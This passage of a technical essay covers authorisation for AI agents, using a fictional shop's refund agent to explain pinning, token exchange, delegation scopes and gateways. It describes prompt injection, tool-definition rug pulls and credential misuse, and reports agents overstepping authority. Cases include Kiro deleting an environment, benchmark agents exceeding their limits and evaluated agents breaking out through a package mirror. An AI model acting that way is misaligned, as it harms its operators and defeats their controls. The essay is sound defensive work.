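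The fourth change concerns how features are withdrawn. MCP once added request batching and removed it in the next release without warning. *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026) now requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. The maintainers can shorten this to 90 days if the feature has a serious security flaw that nobody can fix in place. The policy covers only the protocol, so the owner of an MCP server can still change or remove a tool without notice. The refund contract includes a support date for this reason.

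### Contracts imposed on agents

The contract for `issue_refund` binds every caller of one operation, and the Payments service enforces it. Other contracts bind one agent across all the operations it uses, and the agent's host or a separate monitor enforces them. A limit of 30 model calls per ticket belongs in this second kind of contract, because no single service can monitor all of the agent's actions.

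*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) concentrates on budgets. It describes a research system in which two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill before anyone noticed. The paper's contract has seven parts: permitted inputs, required outputs, the agent's tools and skills, resource limits, a time limit, criteria for success, and conditions for stopping.

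Ye and Tan tested resource limits in contracts on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. Under contract, the pair had 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds. Without a contract, it had unlimited tokens and up to six rounds. The contracts cut average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461, and made it far more predictable. The success rate fell from 60.0% (42 problems) to 52.9% (37 problems). The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 70 problems the test could easily have missed a real loss. The agents under contract also received running updates on their budget, so the experiment does not show how much of the saving came from the limits alone.

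One call can overrun a budget of this sort, because the monitor can count a call's tokens only after the call ends. In another of Ye and Tan's experiments, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. For refunds, the service should check the amount before it pays.

Behavioural contracts cover conduct as well as spending. The framework that Bhardwaj and colleagues restate combines preconditions, invariants, policies on matters such as tool use, and recovery actions. It divides the rules into hard ones, which the agent must never break, and soft ones, which it may break briefly. An agent satisfies the contract with parameters (p, δ, k) if two statements hold:

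- With probability at least p, it breaks no hard rule during the whole session.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it meets falls below 1 − δ, that share recovers within k steps.

For the refund agent, a hard rule might be that only the ticket's author can receive a refund, and a soft rule might be that replies should be polite. With 500 requests a day and one session for each, setting p at 0.99 would still allow an average of five sessions a day to break a hard rule. The shop should therefore put monetary limits in the Payments service, which can refuse every call that exceeds them.

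Some rules concern the order of events, which a schema for a single call can't express. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) presents ContrAgent, which checks an agent's whole sequence of tool calls. Each contract pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee about its behaviour, both written in temporal logic. The shop could require the agent to look up an order before refunding it and to email the customer at some point afterwards. Refunding without a lookup breaks the first rule at once, but the second rule stays open after a refund because the agent may still send the email.

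A second agent is a weaker check than it appears because the two agents tend to fail on the same tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both used the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks on which either failed. If each agent failed on 10% of tasks, that overlap would mean both failed on about 9.5% of tasks, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing that model from a different vendor did not reduce it significantly further.

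### When a tool definition changes

A person who approves a tool approves its definition at that time. Shen and colleagues call a server's change in behaviour after passing an audit a "rug pull". Metere (2026) observes in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* that a typical host accepts whatever tools a server lists, including any it adds later. A server can therefore present a harmless schema at first and change it before the agent makes a call.

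Pinning guards against changes to a tool's definition after someone has approved it. At approval, the host computes a hash of the definition, a short value that changes if any character of the text changes. Each time the host fetches the list of tools, it recomputes the hashes and blocks any tool whose hash has changed until a person has reviewed it. The hash has to cover the whole definition, including the descriptions inside the schema, where an attacker can hide instructions. Pinning also delays legitimate corrections, since each one needs a new approval.

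Signing establishes who published a definition. The publisher signs it with a private key, and the host verifies the signature with a public key it already trusts. Metere's system, built to let an agent use Google's Gmail server safely, verifies signed statements about servers and permits only listed tools on each. If an agent is tricked into calling an unlisted tool such as `delete_everything`, the system refuses the call before anything reaches the network. The signed statement covers the server's identity and the sensitivity of the data it may handle, but not its tool definitions, so the definition of a listed tool could still change. Hashing or signing a definition also doesn't reveal changes to the code behind it.

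Changes made in good faith can also mislead an agent. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) describes an order system in which "cancelled" covers both orders cancelled by customers and orders closed because payment timed out. The developers then add the status "expired" for the second group. A payment may arrive after the order has expired, and refunds may already be in progress. An ordinary client that doesn't recognise the new status might stop with an error, but an agent may well read "expired" as a closed return window and refuse a refund to a customer who paid and received nothing.

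The shop should therefore treat an edited description as a new version, and test each new version with its agents as well as its code. It could replay old tickets against a simulated Payments service and compare the calls the agent makes under the old and new definitions. Each ticket needs several runs because the agent's behaviour varies. If a new description causes a wrong refund in 1% of runs, 100 independent runs have a 63% chance of revealing it, and 300 runs have a 95% chance.

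MCP has no version field for tools, but the shop can put the version in the name and offer `issue_refund_v2` alongside the original while it moves its agents to the new tool. The two tools must share one set of limits, or an agent with access to both could refund $100 through each.

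## Delegated authority: whose permissions an agent uses

The contract for `issue_refund` sets the same terms for every caller, but the Payments service must also determine who may call the operation. For an agent, that depends on whether it uses its own permissions, those of the person it works for, or only the permissions that both have.

Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should have only the permissions its task requires. Delegation means giving another party the authority to act on one's behalf, and attenuation means delegating less authority than one has. For example, the fictional shop's support manager, Dana, can refund any amount. If she lets the agent refund at most $100, she attenuates the authority she delegates. PocketOS violated least privilege when it created a token for managing web domains that could also delete its production database.

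### Borrowed credentials, a separate identity or both

An agent can get its authority in three ways, which differ in what they permit and in what they leave in the service's log:

| Arrangement | What the agent may do | Who appears in the log |
|---|---|---|
| It borrows its user's credentials | Everything the user may do | The user |
| It has an identity of its own | Whatever the shop has granted the agent | The agent |
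| It acts for the user under a token naming both | At best, only what both may do | The user and the agent |

Letting an agent borrow a person's account takes the least work. NIST's August 2026 article *Back to the Future* describes a common pattern in which people give agents their passwords or run them on their own computers under their own accounts. If Dana lent the refund agent her login, the log would show her name beside a wrong refund whether she or the agent had issued it. The agent would also gain permissions unrelated to refunds, such as closing customers' accounts.

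NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The shop could then revoke a faulty agent's access without locking Dana out. But an agent that serves every customer needs permission to refund every customer, and a log entry that reads "refund-agent" doesn't show whose request the agent was handling.

A token can name both the user and the agent, so that neither is missing. It also lets the service limit the agent to permissions that both hold, a rule Snowflake adopted in September. But this requires a user who can delegate. A nightly job that retries failed refunds has no user, so it must run under its own identity.

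### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

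A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. A refund agent with its own identity could easily become one. Suppose a customer asks about order A-1024, which belongs to someone else. The agent's permissions cover all orders, so it could look up the order and email the details to the wrong person.

Tools can also be confused deputies. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in MCP servers that run on the user's computer. The user approves a single tool call, but the server process behind the tool can usually open any file that the user can. In Anthropic's MCP server for Git, one tool could add a file from outside the project and another would then return its contents, so an attacker who influenced the file's name could obtain stored passwords. Starting from a catalogue of 21,097 servers, Huang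 and colleagues confirmed 150 such vulnerabilities. They began each test at the tool call, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model could be tricked into making that call.

Audience restriction addresses part of the problem. If a token names the Orders service, the Payments service rejects it, so a malicious or compromised service can't use a token it has received to access another service. This check guards against misuse like that in the October attack on Railway, where a build credential worked on a second system.

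An audience check would not have protected the billing records, because the compiler was allowed to use the system it was writing to. To block the write, the operating system needed information showing that the request came from a user who had no right to that file. OAuth token exchange can provide this information to a service.

### A token exchange for the refund agent

OAuth is a family of standards that lets one program obtain limited access to another without the user's password. An authorisation server grants this access by issuing tokens. Token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardised in 2020, lets a program trade the tokens it holds for a new one with a different audience or a narrower scope.

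Suppose Maria was logged in to the shop's website when she reported her broken lamp, and the website stored a token identifying her with the ticket. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The host program sends the authorisation server two tokens. Maria's is the subject token, and the refund agent's own is the actor token. The host asks for a new token that the Payments service will accept, with the scope `refunds:create`.
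2. The server verifies both tokens and checks that the agent may act for Maria. Her token can state this in a field called `may_act`.
3. The server applies the shop's policy. Maria may claim refunds only on her own orders, and the agent may issue refunds to any customer. The two permissions overlap only on Maria's orders.
4. The server issues a token that expires after five minutes (300 seconds):

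```json
{
  "iss": "shop-auth",
  "sub": "customer-5501",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" },
  "aud": "payments",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "iat": 1796472000,
  "exp": 1796472300
}
```

5. The model calls `issue_refund`, and the host attaches the token without showing it to the model.
6. The Payments service checks the token's signature, audience, expiry time and scope. It then confirms that the order belongs to customer 5501, pays the refund and logs both names.

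The Payments service would therefore refuse a refund on A-1024, whether the agent had swapped two digits or followed an injected instruction. The exchange relies on the host to attach the token for the right ticket. If Maria had written by email, the shop would have no subject token and would have to ask her to log in first.

The token also leaves out the $100 limit, which the Payments service still has to enforce. With an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, the shop could put the order number and the amount in the token. Another extension, DPoP, ties a token to a cryptographic key that the client holds, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

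The overlap in step 3 comes from the shop's policy; the standard doesn't guarantee it. If the refund agent delegates to a second agent, token exchange can record both by nesting one `act` field inside another. *Bounded Agents* points out that recording a chain of delegation doesn't narrow the authority at each step. A poorly configured authorisation server could give every agent in the chain the same broad scope while still recording each agent's identity correctly.

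### Standards for agent identity in late 2026

Neither NIST nor the IETF has finished a standard for agent identity. NIST began its work in February 2026 with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for a possible project at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a 10 November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The listing still describes the demonstration project as planned.

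In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, which cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, as Jadhav reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (2026). In October it published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second article in a series that began with *Back to the Future*. The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), now invites comments on a rolling basis.

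The IETF's main document began as *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), whose authors work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. The IETF's working group on workload identity adopted it, and by September a working-group draft had replaced it. A workload is a running program, and the draft treats an agent as one. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which can still change. The IETF advises against citing drafts except as work in progress.

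Kasselman and colleagues combine existing protocols rather than propose new ones. Each agent gets exactly one identifier and short-lived credentials cryptographically tied to it. They call static API keys, which are long-lived and don't identify the caller, "an antipattern for agent identity". They also forbid giving the language model access to any credential, since a prompt injection could make it reveal one. If the agent acts for a user, both the access decision and the audit record must account for that user.

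Other proposals differ on how long an identity should last. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends a short-lived identity bound to facts such as the signature of the agent's current code and model, which services would check at every critical operation. Kasselman and colleagues keep the identifier stable and replace the credentials often. A stable identifier makes it easier to follow one agent through months of logs, while the Coalition's approach would let services detect that someone had altered the agent since its last call. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts the IETF framework to platforms that run many agents for each customer and rules out reassigning one agent's identifier to another.

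These proposals suit a company that runs its own agents. They help less when a customer's personal agent logs in to the shop with the customer's password, because the shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is looking at credentials that tie an agent to its user, but this work is at an early stage.

### The Kiro outage

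In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed Amazon employees, reported that Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) the previous December. The employees said that engineers let Kiro make changes with the same permissions as the person operating it, and that the agent deleted an environment and recreated it. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one region of mainland China. It lasted about 13 hours, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026).

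Amazon replied the next day, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) had been set up wrongly, and Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Amazon afterwards introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

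The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. The employees described what the agent did, and Amazon described why the system allowed it. In its reply, Amazon didn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The deletion required both the agent's action and a role with too many permissions.

The disagreement is over blame. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage, so a narrower role would have helped in either case. But an engineer might not have chosen to delete the environment. If engineers rarely make that choice and agents make it more often, a role that was tolerable for a person may be too broad for an agent.

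The arrangement the employees described also makes such disputes harder to settle. When an agent works under its operator's permissions and name, the log may not show which of them issued a command. A token identifying both would fix that, but outsiders could not check the log unless Amazon published it.

### The Agentic Principal Chain

Delegation gets harder to control when agents pass work to other agents. In *Bounded Agents*, published in August 2026, the independent researcher Xabier Muruaga proposes the Agentic Principal Chain. A principal is a person, agent or service on whose behalf a request is made. The chain starts with the person who sets the task and continues through each agent that receives part of it. Software outside the AI model determines each agent's authority, so no agent can widen its own.

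A scope in this model has four parts, written S = (R, A, D, X):

- R is the set of resources the agent may use.
- A is the set of action types it may perform.
- D is the set of data classes it may handle.
- X is the set of forbidden combinations, pairs of actions that may not both occur in one session.

When one agent delegates to another, the software combines the first agent's scope with the scope that the second agent's role allows:

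S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The new agent keeps only the resources, actions and data classes that appear in both scopes, but it inherits every prohibition from either one. Suppose the refund agent hands its emails to a second agent, the reply writer. "Read" opens one order, and "search" lists many:

| | Refund agent's scope | Reply writer's role | Reply writer's resulting scope |
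|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | inbox, orders, payments, email | orders, email, reviews | orders, email |
| Actions | read, search, refund, send | read, search, send | read, search, send |
| Data classes | order, contact | order, contact, marketing | order, contact |
| Forbidden combinations | search + send | search + refund | search + send, search + refund |

The reply writer loses access to the product reviews because the refund agent had no access to them. It may search the orders or send an email, but once it has done one, the software blocks the other for the rest of the session. An injected instruction to collect customers' orders and email them to an outsider would therefore fail, even though the reply writer has permission for each step. The ban on "search + refund" has no effect here because the reply writer can't issue refunds.

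The example works only because the shop has separate action types for reading and searching. If it used one type for both, the ban would also stop the agent from looking up Maria's order and then emailing her about it.

### Why the blast radius cannot grow

Muruaga's proof relies on the weight of each resource and the ceiling on each agent's budget. An agent can reach a resource if two conditions hold:

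1. The resource is in the agent's scope.
2. Its weight is no greater than the agent's ceiling minus the amount already used.

A delegated agent's resources are intersected with its parent's, so it can't gain one that the parent lacked. Its budget ceiling is no higher than the parent's, and its recorded usage starts at no less than what the parent had already used, so it can't have more budget left. The delegated agent can therefore reach only resources that its parent could reach. The same reasoning applies to each further delegation, so the set of reachable resources never grows along the chain.

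Suppose the weights are 0.1 for the inbox, 0.2 for orders, 0.4 for email and 0.7 for payments. The refund agent has a ceiling of 1 and has used 0.2, which leaves 0.8, enough for any one of the four resources. The model's default setting lowers the ceiling by 30% at each delegation, so the reply writer gets a ceiling of 0.7. It inherits the 0.2 already used and has 0.5 left, enough for either orders or email. Once it reads an order, it has 0.3 left and can no longer send an email. The shop would need to raise the ceiling or lower the weights for the reply writer to do its job.

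The theorem shows only that the set of resources doesn't grow. An agent that keeps access to payments can still issue refunds up to whatever limit the service sets. The set can also stay the same size at every step if the roles are broad and nobody lowers the ceilings. The proof covers only a single chain. If the refund agent started ten reply writers at once, each would inherit the same remaining budget, and the shop would need a shared counter to stop them from using it ten times over.

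### What the tests measured

Muruaga tested the model on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, banking, travel booking and the messaging app Slack. To simulate a hijacked agent, the test inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, so it measured whether the rules stopped an attack that the language model had failed to resist. The rules included a declaration, fixed before the session began, of the actions and resources the task involved.

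| Attack in AgentDojo | Success without the rules | Success with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the attack | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Attacks still succeeded in 18 of 609 pairs of task and attack. In 14 of these, the attacker's action was the same type as the legitimate task, such as creating a calendar event. The other four attacks succeeded because nobody had forbidden combining reading and deleting.

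Results on a second benchmark, InjecAgent, depended heavily on having a complete list of forbidden combinations. With the full list, none of its 544 data-stealing attacks succeeded, but 39.9% did when Muruaga removed one pair. Another 510 attacks involved direct harm, often through a single permitted action, and 60.4% of these succeeded even with the full list. The refund agent's most likely failures also involve a single permitted action. For example, refunding a lamp that was never broken is one permitted action on a permitted resource, and only the Payments service's checks and limits restrict it.

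The rules also prevented some legitimate work. On 949 AgentDojo tasks, each run with an attack present, the agent completed 13.9 percentage points fewer when the software refused every action that required approval. With simulated human approval, the drop was 8.6 points. On banking tasks, refusing these actions reduced completion from 68.8% to 50.0%. Progent, an existing system, also blocked every attack in a comparison on AgentDojo while preventing slightly less legitimate work, so a team with a single agent may not need the full model.

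These results assume that the software enforcing the rules is itself secure, that it decides on actions one at a time, and that somebody has listed every dangerous combination. Muruaga wrote the rules for benchmarks whose tools and tasks were already known, which a business facing new attacks can't do. The record of past actions also ends with the session, so the rules don't stop an attacker who reads data in one session and sends it in the next. AgentDojo mainly tests the forbidden combinations and the declared task. The evidence on delegation between agents comes from 99 scenarios that Muruaga designed, all of which gave the expected result.

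### Tasks whose permissions nobody can list in advance

Least privilege assumes that somebody knows what a task requires. That is reasonable for the refund agent, which does one job with four tools, but much less so for an agent that the shop asks to find out why its checkout page is slow. The cause might be in the code, the database or the payment provider's settings, and the agent chooses where to look as it goes. If the shop grants too little access, the agent can't finish, but granting everything that might be useful abandons least privilege.

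The AgentDojo results partly support this objection. The tasks were short and their author knew the tools in advance, yet the rules still blocked legitimate work. They would probably block more of it in longer and less predictable tasks.

But the shop can set useful limits without a complete list. At PocketOS, a staging-only token would have been a sufficient limit, even though nobody could have predicted every file the agent would need. The Agentic Principal Chain lets a task's declaration exclude certain resources, whatever other permissions the agent has. Exclusions protect only against harms that somebody has thought of, as the four attacks that combined reading with deleting show. They therefore work best for a few severe outcomes that are easy to name.

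For everything else, the agent can start with few permissions and request more as needed. SpruceID, a digital identity company, suggested in comments to NIST that an agent should request extra permissions from a person or another authorised agent, in a form that the approver can understand without having followed the task. Progent automatically applies any change that narrows an agent's permissions and requires explicit approval for any change that expands them. In the checkout investigation, the agent could begin with read access to the logs and a copy of the site. Once it had found a likely cause, it could ask for permission to change one production setting for ten minutes.

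Requesting more permission takes time, and NIST warns that people who receive too many requests begin to click "allow" by reflex. An agent that approves requests wouldn't get tired, but it might make the same mistake as the requesting agent if it read the same injected text. Requests are therefore most useful when rare, so the initial grant has to cover most ordinary work.

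## Where authorisation is enforced

Software has to check each of the refund agent's calls against the agent's permissions. The shop could put that check in the agent's prompt, its host program, a gateway between agents and services, a proxy beside each service, or the service itself.

Access control separates deciding whether to allow a request from enforcing that decision. NIST defines a policy decision point as the component that computes access decisions by evaluating the applicable policies. A policy enforcement point carries out those decisions when a request arrives, and a policy information point supplies the facts used to make them, such as who placed an order. Several enforcement points can share one decision point, so the shop can change a rule in one place.

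Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included complete mediation among eight design principles in 1975. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes it as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Checking nearly every route to an object doesn't satisfy the principle, because an attacker or a mistaken agent needs only one unchecked route to gain unauthorised access.

### One refund request, step by step

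Suppose the fictional shop runs a gateway and a separate policy service. Maria's refund for her $40 lamp, order A-1042, then goes through these steps:

1. The model calls `issue_refund`, and the host attaches the token that names both Maria and the refund agent.
2. The gateway, an enforcement point, holds the call and verifies the token. It sends the policy service the customer, agent, operation, order and amount.
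3. The policy service, the decision point, looks up who placed the order, what she paid and how much the shop has already refunded. The Orders and Payments services act as information points.
4. The policy service evaluates the shop's rules and returns "permit", "deny" or "defer". "Defer" holds the call until something changes, such as a person approving it.
5. If the answer is "permit", the gateway forwards the call. Otherwise it returns an error to the agent.
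6. The Payments service, a second enforcement point, checks the token, the order's owner and the limits again before it pays.

The three possible answers come from Fatmi's *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a checkpoint that every agent action has to pass.

The shop can write its rules as policy as code, meaning files that the decision point evaluates and that engineers can review, test and roll back like any program. In the language of Open Policy Agent, a common decision point, the refund rule might read:

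```rego
default allow := false

allow if {
  input.operation == "issue_refund"
  input.order.customer == input.token.sub
  input.order.refunded_cents + input.amount_cents <= input.order.paid_cents
  input.order.refunded_cents + input.amount_cents <= 10000
  input.refunds_last_half_hour < 50
}
```

The first line makes the policy service refuse anything that no rule permits, but policy code can still contain mistakes. InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* describes a rule that allows deployments between 09:00 and 17:00 UTC, but its sample code uses New York time. Another rule is supposed to block destructive plans, but it checks only whether the file's name ends in "-destroy.plan".

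### Five places for the check

| Place | Information available | How a call can get past it | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The task and whatever the agent has read | The model misreads the rule or follows injected text | Retesting whenever the model or the wording changes |
| Host program | The task and every tool call and result | The agent runs a script that contacts a service directly | A copy in every agent's host |
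| Gateway | The caller and arguments of each call; who owns the data only after a lookup | A caller with a credential for the service skips the gateway | One shared policy, updated when any service's operations change |
| Proxy beside a service | The caller and arguments of every request to that service, including those from ordinary programs | A caller reaches the service or its database by another network route | One proxy per service |
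| Service | Its own records, such as who paid and how much, but usually not the task | A caller changes the database directly, or the service's code has a bug | Separate checks in every service |

A check can't apply a rule without the facts the rule depends on. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models as permission checkers for coding agents. Some of the agents' commands cancelled a job by its number, and the arguments didn't show who owned the job. Even with the ownership rule spelled out, the checkers missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations, compared with 4% when they could also read the results of the agent's earlier queries.

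Rules in a prompt have the same weakness. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding company rules to the prompt reduced violations from 95.3% to 40.7% of risky cases. The agents still lacked the facts about particular people and records that they needed to apply the rules.

A coding agent's actions are hard to check in the host program because a single tool call can run a script whose effects don't appear in the call. In *ActPlane* (2026), three methods of checking tool calls detected 34–40% of violations. A check in the operating system, where the script's actions are visible, detected 77.2%.

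Checks written as ordinary code add little delay. On a single machine, the gateway in *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to process a request for the list of tools, and Fatmi's checkpoint took 2.2 milliseconds to decide on an action. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports 20.4 milliseconds per call when each decision required two network lookups, or about one second over a task of 50 calls. Uppala estimates that a model typically takes between half a second and 30 seconds to respond, so users would rarely notice these delays. InfoQ nevertheless sets a limit of 100 milliseconds per decision, because teams tend to bypass slow checks. Using a language model as the checker adds the delay of another model call.

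### Why permissions must not depend on the prompt

The argument for enforcing permissions outside the prompt has four premises:

1. A permission should hold on every call, including calls the agent makes after reading hostile text.
2. A rule in the prompt affects a call only through the model's choice of what to do.
3. That choice can vary between runs, and outsiders can influence it through the text the agent reads.
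4. Software outside the model can compare the call with the shop's records, whatever the model has read.

The first three premises imply that a prompt can't guarantee that an agent stays within its permissions. The fourth describes an alternative that can, at least for rules that software can check.

Premise 1 applies only to hard rules, such as a refund limit. Soft rules, such as politeness, can stay in the prompt. Premise 4 covers only rules that someone can state precisely and facts that the shop has on record.

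*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules that depend on the model's cooperation "Pretty Please" policies. It recommends using them to guide the agent but relying on a hard mechanism wherever one is available. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that 5 of 14 policy layers in production systems still depended on the model obeying its prompt.

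### What happened when a gateway hid forbidden tools

In May 2026, Uppala tested whether models would stay within their permissions when a forbidden tool suited the request best. The test used 200 adversarial tasks and a registry of 507 tools. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue a $5,000 refund.

Each model attempted the tasks under three conditions. In one, it received permitted and forbidden tools with no guidance. In another, the prompt also listed the permitted tools by name and prohibited all others. In the third, a gateway removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it. The percentages show how often the model chose a forbidden tool:

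| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a model choosing from a list can't choose a tool that isn't on it. The gateway also checks each call when it arrives, in case a prompt injection or a guess leads the model to name a hidden tool.

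The other columns probably overstate how often these models would break the rules in practice, because Uppala forced them to choose a tool on every task. In a separate test, they could decline, and 100 of the requests needed a tool that the agent was not permitted to use. Claude Haiku 4.5, guided only by the allowlist, made no tool call on 99% of these. All three models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

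Hiding tools had mixed effects on legitimate work. On 140 permitted requests, Llama's success rate rose from 77.9% with the allowlist alone to 82.1% when tools were also hidden, but Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5's was low either way, at 19.3% and 18.6%. The gateway didn't block any permitted calls, and Uppala attributes the differences to the change in which tools the models could choose from.

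Hiding a tool also works only if the agent never needs it. The refund agent needs `issue_refund`, so the shop has to check whose order the agent is refunding and for how much.

### Tests on current models

In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on policy violations that used only permitted tools, such as a transfer above a limit. When the model didn't know the policy, more than 98% of the attacks succeeded. With the policy in its prompt, the rate fell to 13–15%, but the model also rejected about 9% of legitimate requests. A separate guard model, trained on examples of violations, reduced successful attacks to about 8%, so even a language model outside the agent doesn't guarantee that the policy is enforced.

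Agents stay within their permissions much more reliably when nobody is attacking them and the rules are complete. Yang and colleagues gave coding agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files, without fully specifying which files or jobs they could change. Agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5 made forbidden changes in 13 of the tasks, those running GPT-5.5 in 54, and those running Qwen 3.7 Max in 24. The researchers then stated the permitted scope in each request, and none of the 384 new runs included a forbidden action.

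This result is good evidence for writing clear instructions. But zero failures in 384 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.8%, or four requests a day at the fictional shop. Also, the scope statements were complete because the researchers derived them from the answer key, which a business doesn't have.

Agents broke their limits more often when this helped with the task. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 on tasks based on real cases of agents overstepping. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and giving them more time to reason made almost no difference. *ScopeBench* (2026) placed the goal beyond a boundary that the user had stated, and models crossed it in an estimated 13–66% of runs. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng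 and colleagues, 2026) found that the models that completed the most tasks also overstepped most, in 43–61% of runs. All three benchmarks deliberately include a temptation, so their rates don't predict how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

The same written rule can reduce violations in one model and increase them in another. In *SOCpilot* (2026), a test of security incident response, adding the same policy text raised a Claude model's violation rate from 36% to 87% and lowered a GPT model's from 54% to 47%. A company that relies on its prompt to enforce rules therefore has to measure compliance again whenever it changes models.

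### How a stray credential defeats a gateway

A gateway protects a service only if every call has to pass through it. Suppose the Payments service accepts an API key, and a copy of that key is in a file the refund agent can read. The agent could then call the service directly, without the gateway checking or recording the refund. A token in an unrelated file gave PocketOS's agent the same kind of direct access.

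Removing credentials from the agent's files may not be enough. Lee and Lee describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI was evaluating agents that had no direct internet access. The agents exploited a package mirror, a server from which they could download software. They used previously unknown vulnerabilities and publicly exposed credentials to reach another organisation's production systems. The evaluation ran without OpenAI's usual system prompts and monitoring. According to Lee and Lee, the incident report found that the production prompt and host software can make such behaviour more than a hundred times rarer, which still does not rule it out.

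InfoQ's design gives the agent no infrastructure credentials. The agent submits a request, the gateway checks it and puts it in a queue, and a short-lived program carries it out. Fatmi adds a signed permit for each approved action, and the software that performs the action refuses any request without one. In Fatmi's test, all 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed. The protection depends on every service checking for a permit, so one old service that accepts a plain API key would leave a gap.

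The Payments service should make its own checks, even if the gateway has already approved a call. It receives requests from ordinary programs as well as agents, it has the latest record of what the shop has refunded, and its check is the last one before money moves. If the rules are kept in two places, however, an engineer may update one copy and forget the other. The shop can reduce that risk by having the gateway and the Payments service use the same policy service, and by keeping only a few fixed limits in the Payments service's own code, such as never refunding more than the customer paid.

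These checks still permit a harmful call that breaks no rule. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested an external monitor that let agents delete files only within the scope of a token. The monitor blocked every deletion outside that scope. But when an agent held a valid token, an attacker induced it to delete files within the token's scope in 31 of 42 trials.

### When the policy service is down

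If the policy service stops responding, an enforcement point can refuse calls (fail closed) or let them through (fail open). Fatmi requires failing closed, and the system denied or deferred the action in all 200 simulated timeouts and shutdowns. This is sensible for refunds. The shop receives about ten requests per half hour, so a short outage would delay a few customers, while failing open would let refunds through without the policy's limits.

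Caching recent authorisation decisions for reuse saves time and can keep work going during an outage. Lee and Lee found that a five-second cache cut the added delay over 50 calls from about one second to two milliseconds. But after they revoked an agent's permission, the cache allowed 99 more decisions before the first refusal. The shop could accept this risk for looking up delivery dates, but it shouldn't cache refund decisions, because each refund changes the totals that the next decision depends on.

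A working decision point can also give wrong answers if it reads the wrong records. In another of Lee and Lee's tests, the software stored revocations in a separate register from the agreements. A check that read only the agreement did not detect the revocation and approved 439 more decisions in 30 seconds.

### When something changes after the check

Even a correct decision can become wrong if the request changes before the service acts on it. For example, the gateway may approve a $40 refund, and the host may then retry with $90. To prevent this, the gateway can include a hash of the exact operation and arguments in its signed permit. The Payments service recomputes the hash from the call it receives and refuses the call if the two hashes differ. InfoQ's sample gateway checks a hash of each infrastructure plan, but InfoQ acknowledges that nothing cryptographically ties this hash to the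 plan that runs.

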